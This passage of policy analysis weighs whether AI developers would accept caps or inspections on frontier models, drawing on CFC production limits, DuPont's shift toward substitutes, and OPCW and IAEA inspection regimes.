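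Most limits would let a developer keep selling its existing models, but customers move to better models quickly, and competitors copy old ones. If development stopped at a fixed level, other companies would probably catch up and prices would fall. The leading developers might then lose most of their profits while users kept most of the benefits, so investors would fight a cap.

A limit can also enrich the companies it restricts. When governments capped CFC production, the remaining supply became more valuable, and the US Congress introduced a tax in 1990 partly to capture the extra profit. Licensing only a few frontier developers might similarly enrich them by keeping out new competitors. That could make a treaty easier to pass, but it would also give the licence holders a reason to defend limits that were no longer necessary.

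The chemical and nuclear cases are better evidence for inspection than for a cap. Most of the chemical plants open to OPCW inspection make no listed chemicals, yet their owners admit inspectors. Power companies let the IAEA install cameras beside their nuclear fuel. Governments could reasonably expect AI developers to accept declarations, licences and carefully limited inspections, even for their best products, if their competitors had to accept the same.

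The closest precedent for a cap is DuPont, which supported limits on CFCs only when it could see what it would sell instead. AI developers don't yet have a comparable replacement, a model that does most of the same work and that outsiders can show to be safe. A law that reserved the market for such models would give companies a reason to develop them, as the prospect of regulation did for CFC substitutes. But DuPont's chemists already knew of compounds that might work, while nobody has yet shown how to prove that a highly capable general model is safe.
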